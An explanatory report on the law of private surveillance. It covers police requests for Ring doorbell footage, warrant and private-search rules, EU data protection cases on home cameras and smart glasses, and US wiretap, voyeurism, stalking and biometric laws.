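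Nobody can edit or delete a Community Request after publication. If the police describe the wrong man, the description stays on the feed, and residents can share it with people outside the area. A permanent record makes it possible to audit what police have asked for, but Ring could keep that record and still let police attach a correction.

### The planned link with Flock Safety

In October 2025 Ring announced a second partner, Flock Safety, whose roadside cameras read number plates in more than 5,000 US cities. The partnership would have let police send Community Requests from Flock's software. Ring said these police would have to follow the same rules as Axon's customers, and that Ring owners could still refuse requests.

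The plan ended after Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement in February 2026 for a separate feature, Search Party, which looks for lost dogs. When someone posts a dog's photograph, software checks the neighbours' outdoor cameras for a match, as 404 Media's *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet* describes. Many viewers immediately saw that a similar system could look for a person.

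Four days later Ring and Flock cancelled their link. Ring said the link would have needed "significantly more time and resources than anticipated", had never launched, and had sent no customer videos to Flock. Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) connects the decision to the backlash. The timing strongly suggests that public anger played a part, though the companies may well have had technical problems too.

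Gioino (2026), in *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*, counts at least 30 cities that had cancelled contracts with Flock since the start of 2025, so the advertisement can't have caused all of the cancellations. Santa Cruz, California, cancelled its contract after Flock told the city that its system had let out-of-state police search the city's data, contrary to state law. Flock says it has since blocked such searches. A homeowner who sends the police a clip to help with a local burglary has even less control than a city council over where the police send it next.

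The cancellation left Community Requests in place, and police can still use them through Axon.

### Live access and warrants

Police get more than selected clips from some private cameras. Axon also runs Fusus, a network that sends live pictures from connected cameras to a police control room. In Detroit's Green Light programme, businesses supply footage to the police. In Little Elm, Texas, residents can put their cameras on a police register, which is much less intrusive than a live feed but tells officers where to ask after a crime.

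If an owner refuses, police can go to the company. Ring's *Law Enforcement Legal Process Guidelines* require a search warrant for video, while a subpoena, which is easier to get, yields only account details such as a name and address. Ring usually tells the owner before it hands anything over. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, it may respond without a warrant and tell the owner later.

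Ring's *Law Enforcement Information Requests* records 536 search warrants for 2019. The company supplied all the requested information in 287 cases, some of it in 136 and none in 113, so about four in five warrants produced at least some information.

New encryption should lower that share. In September 2026 Ring began to introduce what Amazon calls Throw Away the Key Encryption, which Amazon plans to make the default worldwide. Ring's software can use the keys for up to 24 hours to provide features such as alerts. Ring then deletes its copies, and the owner keeps theirs. After that, according to TechSpot, police who serve a warrant on Ring will get account details and video files they can't open. Even *Ring = ICE*, a Fight for the Future campaign page that urges people to turn off their Ring cameras, calls this a big improvement.

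Police will therefore depend more on the owner, who can open the files. Unlike a company, a homeowner with police at the door probably has no lawyer to object to an overly broad request.

### Why a neighbour needs no warrant

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so a private person who searches on her own initiative doesn't violate it, even if she breaks another law. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921) the Supreme Court let the government keep papers that private people had stolen from a man's office. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971) it let police use guns and clothes that a suspect's wife had handed them.

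Logan gives two limits on this freedom. The private person must not be acting at the government's request, and the police must not take the search further than she did. *The Private Search Doctrine After Jones* stresses that who conducted the search and how far the police may extend it are separate questions.

Two cases show how far police can go without a warrant when they follow up a private search. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a parcel of films reached the wrong company, whose staff opened it and read the labels. FBI agents then went too far by watching the films without a warrant. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), a delivery company's staff found white powder in a damaged parcel. Agents could look at the powder again and test it, because the test revealed only whether it was cocaine. By the same logic, a woman who finds one incriminating photograph on her partner's phone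 can show it to police, but the police would normally need a warrant to search the rest of the phone.

Police involvement can turn a private search into an official one. According to the Alameda County District Attorney's *Searches by Civilians and Police Agents*, a civilian becomes a police agent if an officer requested, encouraged, assisted or authorised the search. The Nebraska Supreme Court (2025) looks at how far the government took part, and treats a joint endeavour as official even if the private person started it. Police silence generally doesn't make a search official. *OR relies on Restatement of Agency* discusses an Oregon case in which the police didn't have to warn a housekeeper against a search that might have been a crime.

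A Community Request usually doesn't make the owner a police agent, because the recording already exists and the police ask only for a copy, which the owner can choose to give. That could change if an officer asked her to aim the camera at a neighbour's bedroom window for a month. She would then be filming for the police, who would probably have needed a warrant to do it themselves.

A camera owner's consent covers only her own interest in the recording. A man walking past her door has not consented, and he usually has no say in whether she shares it.

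### Surveillance deputies

Brayne and colleagues call people "surveillance deputies" when they use their own labour and money to watch others on behalf of the state. The practice is much older than the doorbell. Medieval English communities had to report one another's crimes or pay a collective penalty. The three sociologists offer four hypotheses about when it grows:

- Interests converge. The homeowner wants her parcels, the police want footage, and the company wants customers. New York pays people a quarter of the fine when they film an idling lorry, and one of them made $64,000 in 2021.
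- The law encourages it or leaves its limits unclear. Police can obtain by consent what they might otherwise need a warrant to collect.
- Technology makes it cheap. A camera records all day without effort, and companies profit from the fear that sells it.
- Groups are unequal. Deputies may report people with less power more often, though they can also film the police.

These are starting points for research, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The idea fits a Community Request well but Maria's case poorly, since she posted her clip for her neighbours and the police never saw it. Treating every private camera as an arm of the state would miss the harm neighbours do to one another without the state's help.

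Most deputies are volunteers, but the law could compel them to help. Colorado already requires people to report suspected crimes promptly, and Ohio forbids knowingly failing to report a felony. Logan considers what would happen if legislators extended such duties to any useful information. Police would solve some more crimes, but he expects serious damage to trust between neighbours and thinks that people with the least means to protect their privacy would come under the most suspicion. Such a duty would also remove the main safeguard in Ring's system, the owner's freedom to ignore a request.

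### A model law for police access

The Policing Project's *An Act to Regulate Police Use of Lateral Surveillance* is a draft that US legislators can adopt. It is based on the concern that police can expand their surveillance through private cameras without asking elected officials for money or permission.

| Section | What it provides |
|---|---|
| I. Definitions | "Direct access" means police access in real time, on a continuing basis or on demand |
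| II. Subsidies | Police may not join schemes that subsidise private cameras in return for access, unless a legislature expressly allows it |
| III. Authorisation | A legislature must approve direct access; police may go ahead without approval for up to 24 hours in deadly emergencies or during certain crimes |
| IV. Request platforms | Requests must say that owners may refuse, give specific details and offer an opt-out; a description that mentions race needs at least two other descriptors; police may not ask for footage of protests except to investigate a specific crime of a listed kind |
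| V. Court orders | Where police need a warrant for a technology or a type of data, they need it whoever owns the device |
| VI. Data | Police must follow the same rules on storage, sharing and analysis for private recordings as for their own |
| VII. Oversight | Forces with direct access publish a report every quarter; existing audit rules apply, and the state attorney general proposes audits where there are none |
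| VIII. Remedies | Injured people can sue for at least $10,000; courts can stop the access, forces can discipline staff, and prosecutors can't use the evidence against a defendant |

Community Requests would fall under section IV, because police receive only what an owner sends. Ring already follows much of that section. Ring's rule on descriptions is stricter than the draft's in one way, because height, age and sex don't count towards the two additional features. Under the draft, a description as broad as "Black, male, tall" might be enough.

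The exception in section III looks too generous. It would allow live access for up to a day if property damage of more than $100 is in progress, so a teenager spray-painting a wall could be enough to trigger it. A time limit tied to the length of the incident would fit the exception's purpose better.

Section VI is probably the most useful part for anyone wrongly identified by face recognition. If a state bars police from arresting someone on a face match alone, the section applies that rule whether the picture came from a police camera or a porch camera. But it only extends existing rules, so it adds nothing in a state that has no rule on face recognition.

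The draft restricts only the police. It leaves owners free to keep, publish and share what they record, so Daniel would have no claim under it against Maria or her neighbours. He would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection law in Europe or recording and stalking laws in the United States.

### Why a private clip needs the same review

A face search can return a lookalike whether the image came from a private camera or a police camera, and a wrongful arrest does that person the same harm. A still from a doorbell camera therefore needs the same review as one from a police camera.

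Private footage can make such errors more likely. Suppose a police force receives 168 clips after an appeal, finds three faces in each and searches for all 504. Nearly all of these people were just walking past. If none of them is on file, the force would have about 14 innocent people to look into, based on the false alert rate measured for the Cognitec software at a threshold of 0.80. Police should therefore decide from the footage which person they are looking for, and then search only for that person.

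People who send the police a private clip also tend to say what they think it shows. Maria would have described hers as a video of a thief and perhaps named Daniel. A reviewer who has read the neighbours' comments may lean towards a match, as the volunteers in Maryland did, so an investigator should keep the name and the comments from whoever compares the faces.

Ten neighbours who recognise the man are not ten independent witnesses if they all saw a name posted under the same clip, because they may be repeating one person's guess. Someone who names him before seeing the post is a better witness.

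The camera's owner chooses which footage to send to the police. A twenty-second clip of a man carrying off a box looks like theft, but the two minutes before it might show him checking the address on the label. Police should ask for the original file and the footage from before and after the clip, and find out whether anything was stolen before they look for a suspect.

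## European rules on private monitoring

If Maria's doorbell were in Europe, Daniel could probably use data protection law against her for the post that called him a parcel thief. The GDPR places its duties on the data controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and a homeowner can be a controller. Maria escapes those duties only if she is covered by the household exemption in Article 2(2)(c), which excludes a person's "purely personal or household activity" from the GDPR.

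Without the household exemption, people would need a legal ground to keep an address book or film a birthday party. But the limits of household activity are hard to define when one person can publish to the whole world or record a street all day.

### How the courts drew the line

Bodil Lindqvist, who taught confirmation classes in a Swedish parish, made web pages at home for her pupils. Without asking them, she described 18 colleagues, gave some of their phone numbers, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time. She took the pages down when she learned that some colleagues objected, but prosecutors charged her and a court fined her.

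The EU's Court of Justice ruled on Lindqvist's case in 2003. It held that the exemption covers only private and family life, which doesn't include publishing personal data on the internet, where it is accessible to "an indefinite number of people". It made no difference that she had earned nothing from the pages. The judges considered who could open the pages, without asking how many people had.

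After vandals had repeatedly broken the windows of his house in the Czech Republic, František Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite, without sound, and nobody could watch the pictures live. He published none of the recordings. When someone broke another window with a catapult, police used the recording to identify two suspects, one of whom then questioned whether the camera was legal.

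In 2014 the Court of Justice held that the exemption didn't apply to Ryneš's camera, because a camera that covers even part of a public space points outwards from the owner's private setting. Ryneš therefore had to justify the recording, and the judges added that his wish to protect his family and property could justify it.

In the third case, Sergejs Buivids filmed officers in a Latvian police station while he was making a statement, and posted the video on YouTube because he thought they had acted unlawfully. The Latvian regulator told him to take it down. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that the exemption didn't cover him, because anyone could watch the video, and that police officers on duty have data protection rights too. But it told the Latvian court to consider whether he had been acting as a journalist, since the law makes allowances for anyone whose only aim is to inform the public.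 People who aren't professional journalists can qualify, but posting a video online isn't enough on its own.

All three judgments interpret the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. The GDPR repeats the directive's wording of the exemption, so courts and regulators still follow the judgments.

### A working test and what follows from it

Together, the cases and the GDPR's preamble suggest three questions. A "yes" to any of them normally brings in the GDPR.

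| Question | Where it comes from | Usually exempt | Usually not exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an indefinite number of people see the recording? | Lindqvist and Buivids | A clip sent to a sister | A clip on a public account |
| Does a fixed camera watch space beyond the owner's home? | Ryneš | A camera in the hall | A doorbell that films the pavement |
| Does the recording serve work, business or another public role? | The GDPR's preamble | A holiday video | A landlord's film of his tenants |

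Maria's doorbell fails on the second question if it covers the pavement, and her post fails on the first if anyone in the area can join the app. A closed chat between six families would be a harder case.

The woman who filmed the whisky theft may be exempt while she keeps the clip, and even while she searches for the man's face online, but she is no longer exempt once she posts his name publicly. The face search company is never exempt, because the exemption applies only to individuals.

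The cases don't settle how the law treats someone who walks around filming strangers and shows the recording to nobody. The judges in Buivids decided the case on the posting, so they didn't need to say whether the filming alone would have been private. Much of the argument about smart glasses is over this question.

Someone who loses the exemption takes on most of the duties of a company with a security camera:

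- She needs a legal ground. For a doorbell this is usually a legitimate interest, such as preventing burglary. The recording must be necessary for that purpose, and other people's rights must not outweigh it.
- She has to tell people that she is filming, who she is and why, usually with a sign they can read before they enter the picture.
- She should film no more than she needs and delete recordings after a few days unless something has happened.
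- Anyone she records can ask for a copy, and she normally has a month to answer. They can also object to the recording or ask her to delete it.
- She must keep the recordings secure and take reasonable steps to ensure that what she records or writes about people is accurate.

The accuracy rule comes closest to requiring human review before an irreversible action. Maria captioned her clip "parcel thief" without calling the courier, which would have been a reasonable step. But nobody has to approve her post before it goes up. Article 22 doesn't help Daniel because no software made the decision. He can demand deletion, complain to the regulator and sue for compensation, but only after his neighbours have read the post.

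### Fairhurst v Woodard

In 2021 an English court applied these duties to a dispute between neighbours. Jon Woodard of Thame, Oxfordshire, put up a Ring doorbell and several cameras after thieves tried to steal his car. His neighbour, Mary Fairhurst, found that the devices covered parts of her property and could record her conversations. She moved out and sued him for harassment, nuisance and breach of data protection law.

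Judge Melissa Clarke accepted that Woodard had a legitimate interest in preventing crime, then considered each device separately. She found the doorbell's pictures acceptable because it filmed Fairhurst only incidentally as she walked past. But she ruled against the camera on the driveway, because Woodard's wish to protect parked cars didn't outweigh Fairhurst's right to leave home, return and receive visitors without being filmed.

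Clarke considered sound more intrusive than pictures because the devices picked up voices well beyond the area they filmed, and the people speaking might not have known there was a microphone. She found this unnecessary, since most security cameras work without sound and a microphone with a much shorter range would have served his purpose. A doorbell's audio recording can therefore be unlawful even when its video recording is lawful.

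Woodard had also misled Fairhurst about what the cameras could do, so his recording was neither fair nor transparent. Fairhurst won her harassment and data protection claims, but her nuisance claim failed, partly because an appeal court had held that overlooking a neighbour isn't a nuisance. The UK Supreme Court rejected that view in 2023, in a case about flats beside the Tate Modern gallery, so a similar claim might do better now.

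A county court judgment doesn't bind other judges, and few neighbours' deception will be as well documented as Woodard's. Homeowners can still apply the reasoning by turning the camera away from next door, switching off the microphone, and answering truthfully when a neighbour asks.

### When the state has to protect one person from another

Data protection law could have done little to help Eliza Söderman. In 2002, when she was 14, she found a camera that her stepfather had hidden in the bathroom of their home in Sweden. Her mother burned the film. A court convicted him of sexual molestation, but an appeal court acquitted him because the offence required that he intended her to discover the filming. Sweden had no general ban on secret filming at the time.

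She took Sweden to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights and is separate from the EU's court. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life. In 2013 the judges found that Sweden had violated Article 8 because neither Swedish criminal law nor civil law had given her an effective remedy against her stepfather. A few months before the judgment, Sweden had made some kinds of covert photography a crime.

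*Volodina v. Russia (No. 2)* (2021) concerned failures by the police more than gaps in the law. Valeriya Volodina's former partner had put a GPS tracker in her bag, published intimate photographs of her, set up fake profiles in her name and sent her death threats. Russian authorities were slow to open an investigation and let it drag on until it was too late to prosecute him. The court held that Russia had failed both to protect her from repeated online abuse and to investigate it properly.

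These judgments limit how much a country can leave to the household exemption. A camera in a family bathroom may well count as household activity under the GDPR, so another law has to cover it. The Convention gives governments some choice in how they protect people, but they need effective criminal law for the gravest acts. For lesser ones, a civil claim can be enough. Neither judgment requires a country to regulate a tourist's video of a square.

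A 2024 EU directive on violence against women and domestic violence requires member states to make cyberstalking a crime. The offence is intentionally using technology to track someone's movements and activities, repeatedly or continuously, without consent or legal authority, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The maximum sentence must be at least a year in prison. Member states other than Denmark, which has opted out, have until 14 June 2027 to put the directive into national law.

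This definition should cover a tracker in a former partner's car or hidden monitoring software on her phone, but it will not cover ten seconds of video from a stranger's glasses. The directive also criminalises publishing someone's personal data to incite others to harm them. Maria wanted her parcel back, so this offence wouldn't cover her careless accusation, however much it harmed Daniel.

### What the European Data Protection Board says about smart glasses

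Cases about web pages and fixed cameras are hard to apply to smart glasses. On 13 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, adopted its first position on the glasses. *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the eight-page text is preliminary, binds no particular company and names no manufacturer.

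The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) starts from the same case law. The household exemption covers a wearer who sends a video only to a friend or relative, or who uses the glasses for translation in a private setting. A wearer who posts to a public account or uses the glasses for professional, official or political purposes becomes a controller. The Board wants regulators to read the exemption narrowly and judge each case on its facts. It also reminds wearers that criminal law may apply to an exempt recording, and that filming may be inappropriate or illegal in places such as changing rooms, schools and clinics.

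The exemption does not cover the company that provides the glasses. If a wearer asks the built-in assistant about a scene and the company analyses a picture that includes other people, the company may be a controller even though the wearer is exempt. If so, the company can't rely on the wearer to inform those people.

A company would also struggle to find a legal ground for doing more with the pictures. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes the Board's view that consent obtained after a recording "would not be valid". The company could try to rely on its legitimate interests instead, but the Board thinks this would be particularly hard to justify for AI training, which bystanders (anyone a device records who didn't choose it) don't expect.

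On recording indicators, the lights or sounds that tell people a device is recording, the Board makes several suggestions:

- a light that people can see in many lighting conditions
- a shutter sound or a spoken command
- alerts on the phones of bystanders who have opted in
- frames that look different from ordinary glasses

It also says that the indicator should be difficult or impossible to disable and that the glasses shouldn't record while something covers it. That last requirement is the easiest to test. "Visible in many lighting conditions" is much vaguer because it doesn't specify from what distance, in how much sunlight or to what share of passers-by the indicator should be visible.

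The brightness of the recording light may matter less than whether people recognise it. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports a survey by HateAid, a German organisation that campaigns against digital violence, in which 61% of adults didn't recognise the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal. HateAid wants a ban on one of the models, so its figures need some caution. But the technology industry's own association, Bitkom, also found that people want a clear warning. In the survey in its *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), 43% of Germans had used smart glasses or would like to, but 76% didn't want other people's glasses to record them and 82% thought a clearly visible signal was important.

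Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2021) and its Italian counterpart raised doubts about the light in the week Facebook, now Meta, launched its first pair of glasses. The company later made the light larger and had it blink. *Smart glasses* (2026), compiled by France's data protection authority, the CNIL, from the positions of regulators in the G7 countries, records a complaint that nobody has tested such lights thoroughly in the field. It also mentions an older proposal for very small devices to broadcast a signal. This would help a bystander who can't see the light only if her phone can detect the signal and she checks her phone.

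The Board's strongest warning is about combining face recognition with smart glasses, which it says raises "unprecedented questions regarding societal choices" and poses a high risk to people's rights in public. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, warns in *Smart glasses* that future models might identify someone the wearer merely looks at. Article 9 of the GDPR, which sets strict rules on biometric data, would prohibit this in principle.

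A wearer who identifies strangers purely out of curiosity could still claim the household exemption, which would also free him from Article 9. If regulators or courts accept that claim, Article 9's prohibition would apply only to the company that supplies the face matching. A stalker whose software runs entirely on his own device might then face no data protection rule, and stopping him would depend on criminal law.

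### Hamburg against Noerr

Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, took a harder line before the Board had taken a position. *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*, an article by the German law firm Noerr, states that he announced in late July 2026 that he intended to ban Meta's glasses in public. *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe* (Carey, 2026) reports only that he said a ban could be possible. His office does not seem to have issued a general ban since. Gizmodo reports that the city's parliament separately called in September for the glasses to be banned on public transport and in swimming pools, apparently after someone filmed a woman near the Alster lake and the video spread on social media.

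Fuchs's office published its legal reasoning on 10 September in a 53-page report, which PPC Land (2026) describes in detail. Its technicians took apart a first-generation pair and intercepted the app's network traffic. They found the light nearly invisible outdoors and useful only to someone standing close and looking straight at the frame. The second generation's light has better contrast during video recording but stays off while the wearer asks the assistant about the surroundings.

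They also found empty database tables for faces in the app, but no active face recognition. Other researchers had reported in June, before Meta changed the software, that they could trigger such a feature. A regulator's test of one version can't rule out face recognition in a later update.

The Hamburg office compares someone who wears the glasses on a train with the operator of a body camera. It reads the three EU judgments as excluding recordings that foreseeably disadvantage other people, including covert recordings, and concludes that the wearer is usually a controller. The wearer then needs either consent, which is hard to get from people who haven't noticed the camera, or a legitimate interest, which the office thinks the bystander's rights will outweigh in most everyday situations. It sees a possible exception for blind and visually impaired wearers, because the glasses help them get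 about and a cane or guide dog often makes them recognisable. According to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026), this means wearers may generally record only close family and friends.

According to the office, a wearer who lets Meta train AI on what the glasses collect loses the exemption and shares responsibility with Meta, because the recordings then serve a company's purposes. Meta uses this data for training unless the wearer opts out, so a wearer who never opened the settings could be jointly responsible for training an AI model without knowing it.

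Noerr argues that private use of camera glasses is exempt from the GDPR. The exemption covers "purely personal" activity and doesn't mention where it happens, and a holiday clip filmed with glasses serves the same purpose as one filmed with a phone. The firm would confine Ryneš to fixed cameras that continuously record a particular area, as the one in that case did. It accepts that publishing a recording ends the exemption, and that filming somebody voyeuristically or targeting a stranger isn't socially acceptable. It also warns that Germany could isolate itself, as it did over Google Street View, since Sweden, Latvia and Austria have issued guidance without moving to ban the glasses.

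Noerr seems partly right about Ryneš. Taken literally, a rule against filming any public space would apply to a father who films his daughter on a swing, and no regulator wants to pursue him. The firm's comparison of smart glasses with phones is weaker. It says that an observer can't always tell whether someone with a phone is reading or filming, and that what matters is whether the person deliberately hides the filming. But a phone user normally has to hold the phone up and point it, while someone wearing smart glasses can film a whole tram unnoticed without hiding anything. The countries Noerr cites also agree less than it suggests, since its own table records the French view that smart glasses are in principle subject to the GDPR.

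It may be better to distinguish cases by how someone uses the glasses. A short clip of friends with strangers in the background resembles a phone video, whereas recording everyone on the way to work resembles using Ryneš's camera, although the glasses move and his camera was fixed. The Board's examples are compatible with this reading but don't establish it. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and it has not yet had a case about a wearer who films strangers and keeps the file.

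German authorities disagree about the signal light on smart glasses. The Federal Network Agency enforces a separate German law that bans cameras disguised as everyday objects if they are meant for secret recording. Nicolaus (2026), in *Debatte um Smart Glasses*, reports that the agency sees no grounds for a ban, because people can recognise the signal. HateAid argues that selling the glasses is a crime, and in *Big Brother is watching* (2026) it announced a criminal complaint against Meta, its eyewear partners and several retailers. The agency and the Hamburg office apply different laws, but both answers depend on what passers-by can see. A field test with a few hundred people could measure this.

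### The call for a common position

Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a coordinated EU position on smart glasses. Soares reports that they cited face recognition, gaps in the protection of bystanders and new forms of violence against women. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, agreed at a meeting of EU ministers at the start of December 2026 that the glasses need safeguards. She said that their benefits for medicine and disabled people don't exempt them from EU law. But she expressed confidence in the existing rules.

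Her confidence is reasonable on whether the rules cover the companies, since the Board has just explained how they do. It is less convincing when applied to bystanders, who can't use a right against a recording they never noticed. The Commission's answer also doesn't settle the disagreement between Europe's regulators. One German office calls most recording unlawful, while Sweden's authority treats the glasses much like phones.

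The rules on AI training may get looser. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal included an unconditional right to object to the use of personal data for training. The member states' governments removed it from their version, which refers instead to the ordinary right to object, under which a company can sometimes keep using the data despite an objection. The difference matters less for a stranger in the background of a video, because she would have to discover that her face was in the training data before she could object.

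### What a bystander can do

The practical value of these rights depends on whether the person can find out about the recording and identify whoever made it.

| Situation | Most useful first step | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's doorbell films her garden | Ask for a copy, a different angle and no sound | She has to go on living next door |
| A stranger on a tram wears camera glasses | Ask him to stop and delete the recording, or tell the staff | She may not notice, and he needn't give his name |
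| Someone posts a clip of her | Report it to the platform, then complain to the regulator | Other people may have copied it |
| A former partner tracks her car | Go to the police | Proving who planted the tracker |
| A company trains AI on footage that includes her | Object in writing | Proving that she appears in it |

A doorbell is the easiest case because it has an address, and smart glasses are the hardest. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that bystanders would first have to know about the recording and then ask the wearer in person to delete it. Many people would be reluctant to ask a stranger who has just filmed them, and they have no way to check that the stranger deleted the recording.

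House rules can help more quickly than the GDPR, because staff at a pool or a clinic can ask someone to take off camera glasses without deciding whether the wearer is a data controller. Some courts and examination halls already restrict the glasses. In November 2026 the Dutch data protection authority urged venue owners to ban them and advised consumers to hold off on buying them for general use.

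Authorities do sometimes act against individuals. All three leading EU cases began with such action, by a prosecutor in Sweden and regulators in the Czech Republic and Latvia. Spain's regulator has fined many householders, often a few hundred euros, for cameras that filmed the street or a neighbour's property. Britain's ICO, by contrast, has told people who complain about home cameras that it is very unlikely to take enforcement action against the owner, so Fairhurst had to sue.

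There seems to be no Europe-wide count of such cases, so nobody can say how likely a careless camera owner is to face one. The number involving smart glasses is probably tiny. The G7 compendium's section on how members' authorities have supervised smart glasses lists an augmented reality app that the ICO admitted to a testing scheme, the French regulator's plan to raise the subject internationally and a report the EDPB commissioned, but no fines or orders.

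That report has since appeared. According to the EDPB, the sociologist who wrote it found that people sometimes use the glasses to watch one another and collect evidence. Such recordings may never leave the wearer's phone, so a regulator is unlikely to hear of them.

Police and prosecutors can investigate wearers whom a regulator wouldn't pursue. SmarterArticles reports that in September 2026 prosecutors in Paris said they had opened several investigations into the filming of women in the street without their consent. But police also have limited time, and they usually need a victim who knows about the recording.

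Campaigners have therefore taken legal action against the companies, which are easier to find than the wearers. On 24 November 2026, Germany's consumer federation sued Ray-Ban for not telling buyers that using the glasses in public can break privacy law. Two days later, Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses and to stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. The groups expect a ruling by 24 December.

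## Rules on private monitoring in the United States, Australia and China

The United States has no national general privacy law, so it has no household exemption. Around 20 states have passed broad data privacy laws, as Becher notes in *Smart Glasses Are the Next Big Thing in AI*, but these regulate businesses. Someone filmed by a stranger has to look for help in laws written for wiretapping, voyeurism, stalking and face scanning by companies.

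Suppose a man in camera glasses sits down in a crowded café and films Nina at the next table telling a friend about a job interview she has kept secret from her employer. He then chats with Nina for two minutes and films that too. That evening he posts both clips, and her employer sees them.

*Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, recounts the BBC's interview with Dilara, who was 21 and on her lunch break when a man started talking to her and secretly filmed her. The clip, which included her phone number, got 1.3 million views on TikTok, and she received many calls from strangers.

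### Recording what people say

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to record a spoken conversation if the speakers show that they expect nobody to be intercepting it and the circumstances justify that expectation. Under a large exception known as one-party consent, anyone taking part in a conversation may record it, or allow someone else to, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Victims of illegal recording can sue, and a court can award $10,000 without proof of loss.

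Under this law, the man may record his chat with Nina. Whether he may record her conversation with her friend depends on whether she could reasonably expect that nobody was listening in. A woman speaking at a normal volume in a busy café probably couldn't expect that.

About a dozen states are stricter and require everyone's consent. *SB 1130* (2026), an analysis for state legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the four elements of the offence in California. A person must act intentionally, use a device to eavesdrop on or record a conversation, and lack the consent of all parties, and the conversation must be a "confidential communication". A conversation isn't confidential if the people in it could reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it. An injured person can claim $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damage, whichever is greater.

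The last element is the difficult one for Nina. In *Wilkins v. NBC* (1999), a California appeal court rejected the claims of two businessmen whom television producers had secretly filmed over lunch on a restaurant patio. The men had talked in a crowded place and kept talking when waiters came to the table. Mark McCreary, a lawyer whom Becher interviewed, thinks that recording a sensitive discussion in a café can still be illegal. The ruling and McCreary's view can both be right, because the answer depends on how close the tables were and how quietly Nina spoke. These facts are hard to establish months later, although the recording would help here.

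Oregon has a clearer rule for in-person conversations. Nobody may record one unless everyone in it has been "specifically informed", even if other people could overhear it. With a few exceptions, recording without notice is a crime, so the man would probably have broken the law twice.

All these laws protect speech. If he had switched off the microphone and filmed Nina silently, he would generally have broken none of them.

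### Undressing, following and tracking

Voyeurism laws cover silent pictures, but only of certain places or parts of the body. One of California's offences applies to someone who uses a concealed camera to secretly film an identifiable person who is fully or partly undressed. The filming must take place in a room such as a bedroom, changing room or tanning booth, without the person's consent or knowledge, and with the intent to invade their privacy and view their body or underwear. A federal voyeurism law covers federal property such as military bases. Neither law helps Nina, because she was fully dressed in a café.

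Stalking requires a pattern of conduct, so one visit to a café wouldn't qualify, though daily visits could. The US federal offence covers someone who uses the mail, the internet or another means of interstate communication at least twice to pursue a person, intending to harass, intimidate or harm them. The conduct must cause a reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or substantial emotional distress.

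Some states have separate laws on trackers. Florida makes it a felony to put a tracking device on another person's property without consent. California bans using a device attached to a car or other movable object to follow someone's movements, but the ban does not apply if the car's registered owner has consented. A husband who is the only registered owner of the family car may therefore be able to track his wife's journeys in it without breaking the California law.

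### Intrusion, and the different case of a false accusation

Most US states let people sue for intrusion upon seclusion. The usual definition, from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, requires an intentional intrusion, physical or otherwise, on someone's solitude or private affairs that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The victim can sue even if nobody publishes anything. But under the *Restatement*, watching or photographing someone on a public street doesn't normally count as intrusion, since the person's appearance there is open to everyone.

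A place can be private enough for a claim even when other people are present. In *Sanders v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), a reporter took a job at a telephone psychic company and filmed her colleagues with a camera hidden in her hat. The California Supreme Court held that workers in an office closed to the public could object to secret filming by a journalist even though colleagues might overhear them. A café is open to the public, so Nina's claim is much weaker. She might argue instead that posting her plans disclosed a private fact, but she would have to show that the disclosure was highly offensive and that the public had no legitimate interest in it.

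Daniel, whom Maria's post wrongly called a parcel thief, would be better off than Nina in an American court. He could sue for defamation, because Maria published a false statement of fact about him. The Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that a private person must show at least some fault, and carelessness can be enough. Maria's failure to call the courier would be good evidence of carelessness. Defamation law therefore gives people a reason to check before accusing someone, although it only penalises them afterwards. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects the neighbourhood app from liability for what Maria wrote.

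Nina can't use defamation, since both clips are accurate.

### Scanning a face in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private entity to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. The notice must state the purpose of the collection and how long the entity will keep the data. A person whose rights are violated can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the state's supreme court held that a person can sue over a violation without showing any further harm.

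The act would help Nina only if software in the glasses or on a company's server had measured her face, because an ordinary video isn't a face scan. The company would then be the obvious defendant. But the act's definition of "private entity" includes "any individual" and has no exception for household activity, so a wearer who identified strangers out of curiosity could also be liable. That would be stricter than European law if Europe's household exemption covers him.

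The act also influences what companies sell. Ring didn't offer Familiar Faces, its doorbell face recognition feature, in Illinois at launch. Texas and Washington also have biometric laws, but they are aimed at commercial uses.

| Rule | Filming Nina and her friend | Filming his own chat with Nina |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Illegal only if she could reasonably expect nobody to intercept it | Legal, because he takes part |
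| California's consent rule | Probably legal in a crowded café | Uncertain, and also depends on who could overhear |
| Oregon's notice rule | Illegal without notice | Illegal without notice |
| Voyeurism laws | Don't apply, since she is dressed | Don't apply |
| Stalking and tracker laws | Don't apply to one encounter | Don't apply |
| Intrusion upon seclusion | Weak claim in a place open to the public | Weak claim |
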